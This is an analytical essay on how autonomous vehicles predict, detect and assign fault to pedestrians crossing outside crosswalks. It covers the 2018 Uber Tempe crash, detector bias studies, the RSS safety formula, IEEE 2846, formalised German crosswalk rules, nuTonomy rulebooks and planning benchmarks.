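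By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for emergencies, called action suppression, to prevent violent braking for false alarms. During the pause, the car held off braking while the system checked that the hazard was real, or until the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

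When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car still could not avoid Herzberg within the braking limits that Uber had set. Uber had designed the system to sound an alert and slow gradually in that situation, and did not allow it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed by a few miles per hour before the impact because it was approaching a planned right turn.

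### How a crosswalk became a forecast

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, states that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". When Streetsblog (2019), a street-safety outlet, quoted the passage, it marked "jaywalking" with a "sic".

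The software did not assign an explicit goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. In effect, the car expected people to cross where the law gives them the right of way. The engineers may not have had the law in mind, since people do cross more often at crosswalks and a crosswalk is easy to look up on a map. But a forecast has to predict where people will cross, even when that is not where traffic law says they should.

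A predictor can use crosswalks without making this mistake. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that a person standing mid-block will cross, then detects sideways steps that are 100 times as likely from someone crossing as from someone not crossing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, raises the chance to about 50%. If crossing is not among the possible goals, the starting chance is zero, and no evidence can raise it. Uber's system was somewhat less rigid, because it could still project a path across the road from a person's measured speed as long as it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

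The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, which complicates the usual account of her death. The missing jaywalking goal affected only objects the system had already labelled as pedestrians. If Uber had added jaywalking to the list of pedestrian goals and changed nothing else, the system would probably have made the same predictions about her, because it would still have classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object.

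The claim that Uber's car could recognise people only at crosswalks probably goes too far. The investigators' sentence suggests that the lack of a crosswalk caused the wrong label, but both NTSB documents describe the crosswalk rule as part of path prediction, which came after labelling. In its final analysis, NTSB said the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, and it attributed the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

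A broader assumption, that vehicles and bicycles in a lane will move along it, did affect the system's predictions about Herzberg. Whenever the system classified her as either one for long enough, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. That assumption has less to do with jaywalking than with the idea, already present in Washington's 1913 regulations, that the roadbed is mainly for vehicles.

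Uber did expect jaywalkers in other parts of its operation. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly so they would watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. Operators told investigators they routinely encountered such people while the cars were driving themselves. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The NTSB concluded that mid-block crossing "should be an anticipated safety risk" for anyone testing in cities.

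### Which change would have saved her?

NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing as contributing factors. Herzberg had broken Arizona's crossing law, and her blood test showed methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment. NTSB does not assign legal fault, and its findings don't establish how much the jaywalking assumption mattered. One way to judge that is to change one factor at a time and ask whether Herzberg would have lived.

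Uber had limited how hard the car could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation suggests that, at 44 mph, the car needed about 41 metres to stop within those limits. It was farther from Herzberg than that until about 2.2 seconds before impact. A correct prediction before then would have let it stop in time without emergency braking or help from the operator.

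The discarded tracking history is therefore a strong candidate explanation. If the system had kept her earlier positions, it would have had a record of about three seconds of her sideways movement by that point, though it would still have had to give this more weight than its assumption about lanes. A steady "pedestrian" label would probably have been enough too, even without a jaywalking goal, because the system could then have projected her path from her speed.

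The one-second pause is a weaker explanation by itself. If the car had instantly reached its full permitted braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at a little under 20 mph, assuming she was still in the way. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have kept the impact speed at about 35 mph. Removing the pause would have made a large difference only if Uber had also relaxed that limit.

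The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved her even that late. Uber disabled the system whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The factory system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, which slowed the car enough for her to walk clear in 17 of the simulations. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

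Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result may be optimistic. But the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. NTSB describes the factory system as reacting to a person on a collision course, whether or not the person is in a crosswalk. That system could probably have saved Herzberg even with the jaywalking assumption still in Uber's software.

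An attentive operator could probably also have saved Herzberg. Records showed that the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

Visual Expert, a specialist's website, called it surprising that the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, since the NTSB accepted research showing that people become less vigilant when they monitor automation. The NTSB wrote that humans "are very poor at this task". The objection is strong, because Uber could have predicted that some of its operators would stop paying attention. In less than a year before the crash, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, and it rarely reviewed the in-car videos.

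Uber had also used two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut the crew to one. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* also pointed to limited public oversight. These failures explain why so many other protections were missing at once, but even a better-run company would have needed one of those protections to work that night.

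Removing the jaywalking assumption by adding one goal to a list would probably not have saved Herzberg. She might well have lived if Uber had designed and tested its software for people who cross anywhere, because engineers who tried such crossings would have had a good chance of discovering the changing labels and the lost history. The Tempe crash is clear evidence that a legal category had entered a car's software, but much weaker evidence that the category caused the death.

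### What has changed since 2018

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then, its software could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing mid-block and kept an object's history when the object's label changed. Uber had also removed the one-second pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

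The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. In the simulation, the system classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber did the test itself, and because it had changed many things at once, the result does not show how much the new jaywalking goal contributed.

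The Tempe crash is now a historical case. It involved an experimental car with a human supervisor, whereas Waymo says that its driverless cars predict jaywalking. Recent research models still use crosswalks for prediction, but as one input among several.

*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) uses drone recordings of an intersection in Aachen, Germany, to train neural networks that predict a pedestrian's next 2.4 seconds of movement from the previous 1.6. The main model receives the person's position, the time to collision with up to nine nearby vehicles, and four yes-or-no values, each for whether the person is in a particular crossing zone. One zone is a marked zebra crossing. The other three are informal crossing areas, which the researchers drew by hand from the layout of the intersection and the routes people took.

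The extra inputs helped somewhat. With the same training method, a network that used only positions missed a person's final location by 0.503 metres on average, and the fuller model missed it by 0.491. The fuller model made about a third fewer large errors, meaning predictions that were off by more than a metre on average over the whole path, but only 6% fewer predictions that were off by more than a metre at the end. It also used collision times and a different network design, so the crosswalk information may account for only part of the gain.

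The informal zones improve on a map of only official crosswalks because they record where people actually cross. But a person who crosses outside all four zones gets the same four zeros as a person on the sidewalk, so the model has to recognise the crossing from movement and traffic alone. Rezaei, Ayar and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do You Go?*, also built scene features into a pedestrian predictor. Any model that uses such features could learn to rely too heavily on the places where most people in its training data crossed.

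Average errors don't show whether this has happened. An average of half a metre could mean 0.45 metres for nine people in ten and 0.9 metres for the tenth, who crossed somewhere unusual. Developers could check by reporting errors separately for people at crosswalks, at informal crossings and elsewhere. Results broken down this way are hard to find, so it is unclear how much worse the models of 2025 and 2026 are at predicting the movements of people who cross where the map shows no crossing.

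### Whom the detectors miss

A system can predict a person's path only if it has detected that person. Uber's sensors detected Herzberg in time, but research has found that camera-based detectors miss some groups of people more often than others.

Age makes the largest difference. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight widely studied detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. One of the most accurate missed 26.6% of children and 5.1% of adults. At night, the average miss rates rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults. The researchers suggested that size was one reason, since children take up less of an image and detectors tend to miss small figures. Only 591 of the roughly 20,000 people in the sample were children, but nearly every combination of detector and dataset missed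 children at a significantly higher rate than adults.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found almost no overall difference, with average miss rates of 29.7% for darker-skinned people and 30.2% for lighter-skinned people. Three of the eight detectors showed a significant gap, and all three missed lighter-skinned people more often. An earlier study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, however, found that detectors were 2.8% less precise for darker-skinned people in low light, according to *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues criticised that study for using one dataset and two detectors, though their own comparison of skin tones also used a single dataset, which included 789 darker-skinned people. Neither result justifies a general claim about driverless cars.

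Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied posture, using nearly 195,000 images of pedestrians from 31 European cities. On average, their eight detectors missed people seen from the side 6.3 percentage points more often than people seen from behind and 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front. Someone crossing in front of a car usually appears side-on. Hiding part of a person's lower body raised the miss rate by about 21 points, compared with 12 for the upper body.

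Parked cars hide people's legs, so a person stepping out between them mid-block may be harder to detect than someone at a clear corner. This puts many of the people the law calls jaywalkers at a disadvantage, even though the detector doesn't use legal categories. Better detectors reduce the problem. The most accurate one in the study had gaps of no more than 2.5 points between views at the same confidence setting.

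These miss rates come from research software that processed single camera images. A driverless car receives many images a second and may also have radar and lidar, so a 44% miss rate does not mean the car would miss 44% of the children in its path. The figures are more useful for deciding which groups a company should test than for estimating how often its cars miss them.

Even the research figures are mostly missing for wheelchair users. *PMMA* (2026), which presents a new set of images of people with mobility aids, reports that the main driving datasets put all pedestrians in one category whether or not they use such aids. Researchers who rely on those labels cannot calculate a separate miss rate for wheelchair users. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 17,000 images that distinguishes wheelchairs,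 crutches and walking frames, but all its scenes are indoors.

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), every model was worse at recognising powered wheelchairs than manual ones. This is only a small, indirect warning for autonomous vehicles, because the test used just 194 images, 47 of them of powered chairs, and the models had to identify the type of wheelchair, not detect a person in the road. Uber's system had trouble settling on a label for a woman pushing a bicycle, and a person in a powered wheelchair is also an unusual combination of a human body and wheels. A company could find out whether its system has similar trouble by testing it with wheelchair users crossing at corners and mid-block, in daylight and at night.

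## Priority: what a planner may assume a pedestrian will do

Even when a system correctly identifies a pedestrian, it can't predict with certainty whether she will stay on the curb. A car that prepared for every movement a person could physically make would have to drive very slowly past every occupied sidewalk. Designers therefore have to choose which movements a car will prepare for, and their choice affects how fast it drives before anyone steps into the street.

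Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published one detailed answer in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The paper presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care.

### Five rules and a formula

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof of safety because gathering statistics would take too long. Human driving leads to about one death per million hours, and they thought society would expect driverless cars to be a thousand times safer. They calculated that a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate this, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

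No proof could promise that a car will never be in a crash, since a car surrounded by traffic can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. They aimed instead to guarantee that the car would never cause one. That required a definition of careful driving, which they built from five "common sense" rules:

1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't swerve dangerously into someone else's path.
3. Treat right of way as "given, not taken".
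4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid any crash you can, as long as you don't cause another.

They also required the rules to be useful, meaning that they should not produce "overly-defensive" driving, which would confuse other drivers, block traffic and limit how widely companies could deploy their cars. The model therefore balances caution against traffic flow and commercial prospects from the outset.

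The rule about the vehicle ahead leads to the central formula. A car travelling at speed v behind another travelling at speed w is at a safe distance if the gap is at least:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, and vρ is the distance it covers in that time at its current speed. The term ½aρ² adds the extra distance it covers if it accelerates during that time, at a rate of up to a. The next term is its braking distance from the resulting higher speed, assuming it brakes at a rate of at least b. The formula then subtracts the front car's braking distance, assuming that car brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

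Suppose the rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared (m/s²) during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². If both cars are doing 50 km/h and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 13.6 metres. If the object ahead is standing still, there is no braking distance to subtract, and the car needs 25.7 metres.

A situation is dangerous when two road users are closer than the safe distance both lengthwise and sideways. Each must then make a "proper response". The rear car may go on accelerating at a rate of up to *a* during its response time, but must then brake at a rate of *b* or more until the gap is safe again. Anyone who fails to respond properly is responsible for a crash that follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if all road users always respond properly, there will be no collisions.

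The proof depends on the values it assumes. If the front car brakes harder than B, the rear car may hit it without having broken any rule. Setting B very high would cover more cases, but in the extreme the rear car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about everyone else.

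### Pedestrians first or cars first

Developers assign each pedestrian one or more possible routes and decide whether each route has priority over the car's. Priority depends on the type of road and sometimes on traffic lights. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must yield. On some other roads with sidewalks, cars have priority, and they "should not be worried" that someone on the sidewalk will suddenly run into the road.

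RSS only partly matches traffic law. In most of the United States, a person crossing a residential street mid-block has to yield to cars, at least to those close enough to be a hazard, but RSS gives that person priority. On bigger roads, RSS is closer to American law. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues appealed to common sense rather than statute for both arrangements. They didn't explain how to tell the two kinds of road apart, so whoever labels the map has to decide.

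Their first example is a person standing on a residential road. They assume that she responds in half a second and can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s². Under the same formula, she might move 25 centimetres before she responds and another 25 while stopping, so the car must always be able to stop before it comes within half a metre of her. If it is heading straight for her from 10 metres away, with the response time and brakes described above, it can travel at no more than about 26 km/h.

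This gives her less protection than "pedestrians first" suggests. In the example as written, a car whose path clears her by a metre stays outside that half-metre, so it doesn't have to slow down until she moves. Once she is walking at 1.4 metres per second, the distance grows to about 2.4 metres, but by then the car may be close.

Another example contains what looks like a mistake. Someone is running along a residential road at 10 km/h, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the runner's safe distance as roughly 15 metres. With the values they say they used, their formula gives about 5.2 metres. (Leaving out the final division by 2b gives about 15, which may be how the error arose.)

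The mistake matters because this distance also determines blame. If a car enters the runner's path from farther away than the safe distance and the runner hits it, the runner is responsible. If a car pulls out 10 metres in front of a running child and the child hits it, the car is at fault under a safe distance of 15 metres, but under the corrected figure the child is at fault for not stopping, even where pedestrians have priority.

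In the example most relevant to jaywalking, a pedestrian facing a red light stands on the sidewalk at a crosswalk while a car approaches on green. The car has priority, so it may assume that she will stay there and may "drive at a normal speed". If she steps out when the car is at least a safe distance away, it must brake for her. The car is "not responsible" for hitting her if she steps out when it is closer than that.

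### A person steps out 20 metres ahead

The safe distance depends on how fast the car was already going. The table applies the formula to two cars, both with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² during that time, and braking of 6 m/s².

| | Car at 50 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 7.2 m | 4.4 m |
| Braking distance | 18.5 m | 7.3 m |
| Safe distance | 25.7 m | 11.7 m |
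| Speed on reaching a person 20 m ahead | 30 km/h | Stops in time |
| Speed on reaching a person 10 m ahead | 49 km/h | 16 km/h |

(The 50 km/h figure is longer than the 20 metres in the opening example of the woman at the kerb, because that car braked harder and did not accelerate first.)

If the person steps out 20 metres ahead, the faster car hits her at about 30 km/h. Under the red-light rule, the car isn't responsible, because she stepped out inside its safe distance. The slower car stops about 8 metres short of her. She did the same thing in both cases, so the speed the planner chose before she moved decided both whether she was injured and whether she was to blame.

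The car can avoid blame more easily at higher speeds. At 30 km/h, it is blameless only if the pedestrian steps out less than 11.7 metres ahead, a limit that rises to 25.7 metres at 50 km/h. California's immediate-hazard test works the same way. The red-light example does not require the car to approach more slowly, though a "normal" speed is presumably a legal one.

Engineering choices also affect when a pedestrian is to blame. If the car responds in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.5, its safe distance at 50 km/h falls to 19.8 metres, and a person who steps out 20 metres ahead has done so in time. It seems right that pedestrians should bear less blame when the car responds faster, but a company could also shift blame onto them by declaring a cautiously long response time for its car.

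The assumption that a pedestrian will wait is easiest to defend at a traffic light. Signals would be pointless if cars with a green light had to slow down for everyone waiting at a red one, and the pedestrian will get a turn to cross. The assumption is harder to defend in the middle of a block, where a pedestrian may never get a turn.

Extra caution can also add little travel time. The car in the example could have stopped within 20 metres at speeds up to about 43 km/h. Driving at 43 km/h instead of 50 adds just over a second to every 100 metres. A developer who rejects that slowdown as overly defensive should be able to explain why saving the second matters more than reducing the danger. The answer will depend on how many people step out on such streets.

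A car that follows RSS could still slow down for the woman at the kerb. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the RSS limits for extreme cases, and wanted the ordinary driving policy to be comfortable enough that cars would rarely reach them. But RSS gives the car's designers no reason to make it slow down for her, and they could prove the car safe in the RSS sense either way.

### When the other person is in the wrong

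RSS limits a car's priority with the rule that right of way is "given, not taken", so a green light never entitles a car to drive into someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car stuck in a junction after its light has turned red. A driver approaching on green must brake for it if there is enough room to stop. The same applies to pedestrians who entered the road at a safe distance, whether or not the law allowed them to be there.

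The car also has a duty to evade. Once a situation is dangerous and the other party isn't responding properly, the car must predict what will happen if that party carries on as before. If it can avoid a collision by braking harder or steering away, it must, as long as it stays within set limits on both and still meets its duties to everyone else.

The duty to evade could change the outcome of the 20-metre example. Suppose the car at 50 km/h can actually brake at 8 m/s² and was holding a steady speed when the person stepped out. It could then stop in about 19 metres, so it would have to brake that hard and would be responsible if it didn't. The car is therefore "not responsible" for hitting someone who steps out too late only if it had no such way to avoid the collision.

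Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define an evasive manoeuvre as one that avoids the collision. If a crash is unavoidable, their definitions don't appear to require a car with priority to brake to make it less severe. Hitting a pedestrian at 20 km/h is better than at 40, and most engineers would surely build a car to brake anyway. But Uber's test car in Tempe had no such provision, so a specification should state this duty explicitly.

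The rule on limited visibility seems made for an example that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give, a child behind a parked car. They note that drivers often say "but I couldn't see him", and others often reply that the driver should have been more careful. Under RSS, the car must allow for a hidden road user moving at any speed in any spot it can't see, unless this would make the situation "unreasonable". What counts as unreasonable depends on the place, who has priority, and limits that somebody has to choose.

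The exception is very broad for pedestrians. The car may assume that someone hidden from view "will not perform a cut-in", meaning suddenly enter its path. That assumption excludes most of the danger the rule was supposed to cover. If a child runs out 10 metres ahead, a car doing 50 km/h hits the child at almost full speed, and a car doing 30 km/h hits at about 16 km/h. The formal framework lets a developer choose stricter limits, for example by having the car allow for hidden children running into the road near schools, but the published example doesn't do this.

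The guarantee of no collisions holds only if everybody makes the proper response. A company can program its cars to do this, but a five-year-old, a drunk person or someone who is blind may fail to, and the proof then offers them no protection.

The word "responsible" can also mislead. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS can produce odd results when a vehicle departs from the proper response and other road users benefit. In the 20-metre case, only the pedestrian is responsible under the formula, although the car's speed was clearly one cause of the injury. Whether a court would also blame her depends on negligence law, not on a company's formula.

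### An industry standard for foreseeable behaviour

RSS is one company's proposal. IEEE 2846, a standard written by an engineers' association, addresses the same problem for the whole industry (IEEE, 2022). It lists assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build safety models such as RSS. These assumptions concern "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

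In slides summarising the final draft, IEEE's working group (2022) showed a car approaching a pedestrian and asked whether a human driver would expect that person to jump sideways into the road without warning, implying that the driver would not. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* illustrated the standard with a car driving at 40 mph alongside a person on a sidewalk. With the response time and brakes used above, that car would need about 39 metres to stop.

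The standard treats some lawbreaking as foreseeable. Its crossing scenario includes people who walk against the signal, and one of its intersection scenarios includes road users who violate the right of way. But the working group's slides describe the crossing scenario as covering pedestrians "in or near the crosswalk zone", and the scenario with hidden road users takes place at an intersection. A woman who steps out between parked cars halfway along a block doesn't quite fit either description. The group presented its scenarios as building blocks, not a complete list, so a developer could combine them to cover her, but one who worked only through the list might leave her out.

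For each scenario, the standard identifies the quantities that need a limit, such as a pedestrian's maximum speed, sideways acceleration or response time. The slides give these limits as symbols without values, so developers still have to choose the numbers. To help them, the working group reviewed 30 technical documents. Its table of pedestrian speeds labels some of the results "jaywalker". In one study, jaywalkers averaged 1.8 metres per second and reached at most 4.6, while in two other studies people in crosswalks averaged between 1.5 and 1.9. The highest figure in the table is 12.4 metres per second, for a running jaywalker, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed, and a car that allowed for it everywhere would have to drive extremely slowly.

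Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to find realistic limits by measuring what people do. They used almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit was 50 km/h. A program searched the recordings for four scenarios based on the standard and extracted the most extreme value of each quantity.

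Pedestrians moving alongside a car never moved sideways faster than 0.22 metres per second, while those crossing without a crosswalk reached 8.24. If a car used the lower figure for someone walking a metre from its path, it would calculate that she needed about four and a half seconds to reach it, when at a normal walking pace she would need less than one.

The low figure comes partly from the scenario's definition. The scenario covers only people whose paths are not expected to cross the car's, so anyone who turned into the road fell under the crossing scenario instead. The measurement shows how people on a sidewalk move while they stay on it. A car can't use it to predict whether someone is about to leave the sidewalk, because it would need the answer before it could choose the scenario. IEEE's own version has the same problem, since it describes a road user who "stays in its path".

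Crossings were also common in the data. The program found 1,464 cases of a pedestrian crossing without a crosswalk, about one for every three of the 4,416 cases of a pedestrian alongside a car. Three hours on a campus street may not represent other roads, but stepping into the road there easily had a "measurable rate of occurrence". The highest acceleration recorded for a crossing pedestrian, 6.45 m/s², may be a measurement error, since it is about twice the estimate for Bolt that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite.

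A developer could avoid choosing one scenario by having the car plan for both. The car would treat the person as likely to stay on the sidewalk, but would drive slowly enough to cope if she turned. How slowly depends on how likely she is to turn and how much delay the developer will accept. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" does not specify either the likelihood or the acceptable delay.

Regulators had done little to answer these questions when the working group made its slides. The slides list only two such assumptions in existing regulations, and both concern one vehicle following another, not a person on a sidewalk. A United Nations rule on automated lane-keeping treated it as an emergency manoeuvre when the automated car itself had to brake harder than 5 m/s². German rules let a car assume that the vehicle ahead would brake at no more than 10 m/s².

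In April 2025, IEEE published IEEE 3321, a companion document to the standard, which advises developers on how to choose and check values. In May 2026, it published an amendment covering additional scenarios and road users, and it planned a workshop that July to consider new projects (IEEE, 2026). According to the IEEE working group's page, following the standard does not guarantee that a system is safe, and prediction and perception errors are outside its scope. The standard would therefore not have directly addressed the changing labels in Uber's car.

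It is much harder to establish which driverless cars use these models in 2025 and 2026, or what values they use for pedestrians. RSS doesn't depend on how a company implements it, so it could serve as a final check on trajectories from many kinds of planner, including a neural network. NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, has developed a comparable model. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, Nistér, Lee and colleagues promise that a car using this model will not contribute to an unsafe situation, but acknowledge that nobody can guarantee safety regardless of what others do. As with RSS, how much the promise protects a pedestrian depends on what counts as contributing.

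### Germany's crosswalk rule as computer logic

Besides expressing priority in formulas, researchers have tried to translate traffic law into logical rules that a computer can apply. Section 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation (§26 StVO) requires drivers to let pedestrians cross at a marked crosswalk if they recognisably want to use it. Unlike the Illinois rule, this covers people who are still waiting at the kerb. To apply it, a computer needs some way to tell whether a person wants to cross.

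*Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022), a German paper on formal behaviour specifications, treats anyone standing in the area leading onto the crosswalk as wanting to cross. It warns that court rulings could refute this assumption.

Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, tested a similar assumption on two imagined scenes. They divided the space around the car into a grid of zones and wrote rules that work in sequence:

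1. If the crosswalk markings are in the zone ahead, the car has detected them.
2. If the car has detected the markings and the blue crosswalk sign, and is near them, there is a valid crosswalk.
3. If there is a valid crosswalk and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If a pedestrian intends to cross, the car must stop.

In the first scene, a pedestrian walks straight onto the crosswalk. The rules work, and the car stops. In the second, the pedestrian crosses just beside the markings, between the crosswalk and the approaching car. The pedestrian is now in a different zone, so the computer doesn't classify them as near the crosswalk or intending to cross. The car keeps its lane and speed, and hits the pedestrian.

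Before writing the rules, Salem and colleagues analyzed how the law applied to both scenes and concluded that the driver had to let the pedestrian cross in each. They counted both pedestrians as near the crosswalk. The mistake behind this result was in how they turned "near" into a zone on a grid, which made the pedestrian's right narrower in the program than in the legal analysis.

A check for logical errors would not have caught the problem. The software confirmed that the rules didn't contradict one another, but a car following consistent rules can still run someone over. Salem and colleagues found the problem by working through a slightly different scene and comparing the result with what the car ought to do. They had written down the assumption that a person's position shows their intention, so they could see which rule to change.

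Salem and colleagues dropped the requirement that the pedestrian be in a particular place, so the car now stops in both scenes. It also stops for every pedestrian standing on the sidewalk close to a crosswalk, including people who are only waiting for a friend. They suggested that later versions could use posture to distinguish these people from those who intend to cross. They also cited German court decisions that in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross outside the markings, so the broader rule may be closer to the law as well as safer.

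This exercise on paper, using two scenes and one section of the traffic code, shows how a rule written to protect pedestrians can end up protecting only those who stand in the right spot. It doesn't show that any car on the road would make the same mistake. *Risk Management Core* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, proposed a more direct remedy: including irregular crossing near crosswalks in the specification from the start. The group considered this feasible because existing prediction software could estimate whether such people intended to cross.

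Either remedy would make some cars stop when nobody wants to cross. Developers can measure how often that happens and narrow the rule as their predictions improve. Starting with the narrow rule is more dangerous, because a car might hit someone before developers learn that the rule leaves that person out.

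## Fault: collisions that count and collisions that do not

Engineers can tell a planner to avoid hurting people, or to avoid being to blame when people get hurt. Both instructions usually produce the same driving, because a car that avoids collisions also avoids blame for them. The driving can differ when a crash is unavoidable, or when the car would have to slow down to guard against someone else's mistake.

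### Rules in a ranked order

nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, wrote such instructions in the form of a "rulebook", which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) explained in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the car complies fully and rises as the violation gets worse. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit, for instance, can count how long the car spends above 45.

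The rulebook also ranks the rules. If the ranking is complete, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and uses a lower rule only to break a tie. A car may cross a double line to avoid an obstacle because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line.

In one of their proposed rules, Censi and colleagues measure harm as the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Energy rises with the square of speed, so hitting someone at 40 km/h would score roughly four times as badly as hitting them at 20 km/h. A car with this rule tries to avoid the collision and, if it can't, slows down as much as possible. Where the person was crossing and who had the right of way make no difference.

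In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car can't stop for an obstacle in its lane, and swerving would take it into an oncoming vehicle. They split the collision rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. They wrote that this captured the whole idea of RSS.

Researchers tried the ranking on the planner of a test car travelling at 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h). They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and limited the car's braking so that it could not stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because that path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming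 the wrong way, accepting a higher crash speed to avoid being at fault.

That choice is defensible because swerving would have made the driver in the opposite lane, who had done nothing wrong, suffer for someone else's mistake. Neither example involves a pedestrian, and Censi and colleagues called their examples "illustrative", not the exact specification that nuTonomy used.

But applying the same ranking to pedestrians could be dangerous. Suppose a woman steps out mid-block and the specification treats a collision with her as her own fault. The car can brake in its lane and hit her at 20 km/h, or steer into an empty parked car. Hitting the parked car would be the driver's fault, so a planner that ranks fault first hits the woman. Because lower-ranked rules only break ties, no injury to her could outweigh a dent in the parked car. If the harm rule ranked first, the planner would hit the parked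 car, and fault would matter only between outcomes that were equally harmful to people.

nuTonomy's sketch of a rulebook for a driverless taxi does put human safety at the top. Censi and colleagues thought the other priorities were open to discussion, and that national regulations should settle the ones concerning safety and liability after a public debate. At the time, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

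### The "no at-fault collision" score

Blame also enters through benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) described nuPlan, a benchmark from the driverless-taxi company Motional with 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A simulator puts a planner in control of the car in a recorded scene and scores how it drives.

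One part of the score is "no at-fault collisions". The planner gets 1 if it has none, 0.5 if it hits a single object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. This number multiplies the rest of the score, so one at-fault collision with a person makes the whole scene's score zero.

*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for systems that drive from camera and lidar data, adapted the score as follows:

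score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) ÷ 12

NC is the collision score, and DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it doesn't. The bracket combines time to collision, progress along the route and comfort. Researchers still use this formula, for example in *PlanWAM* (October 2026) and *ReactDrive* (November 2026). HUGSIM, another benchmark, defines a collision the same way, according to *Latent-WAM* (2026). nuPlan also remains in use, although Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) noted in *Sequence of Expert* that its online test was unavailable.

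*nuReasoning* (2026), by Huang, Liu and colleagues at Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, introduces a benchmark of 20,000 unusual driving scenes and uses a similar collision score.

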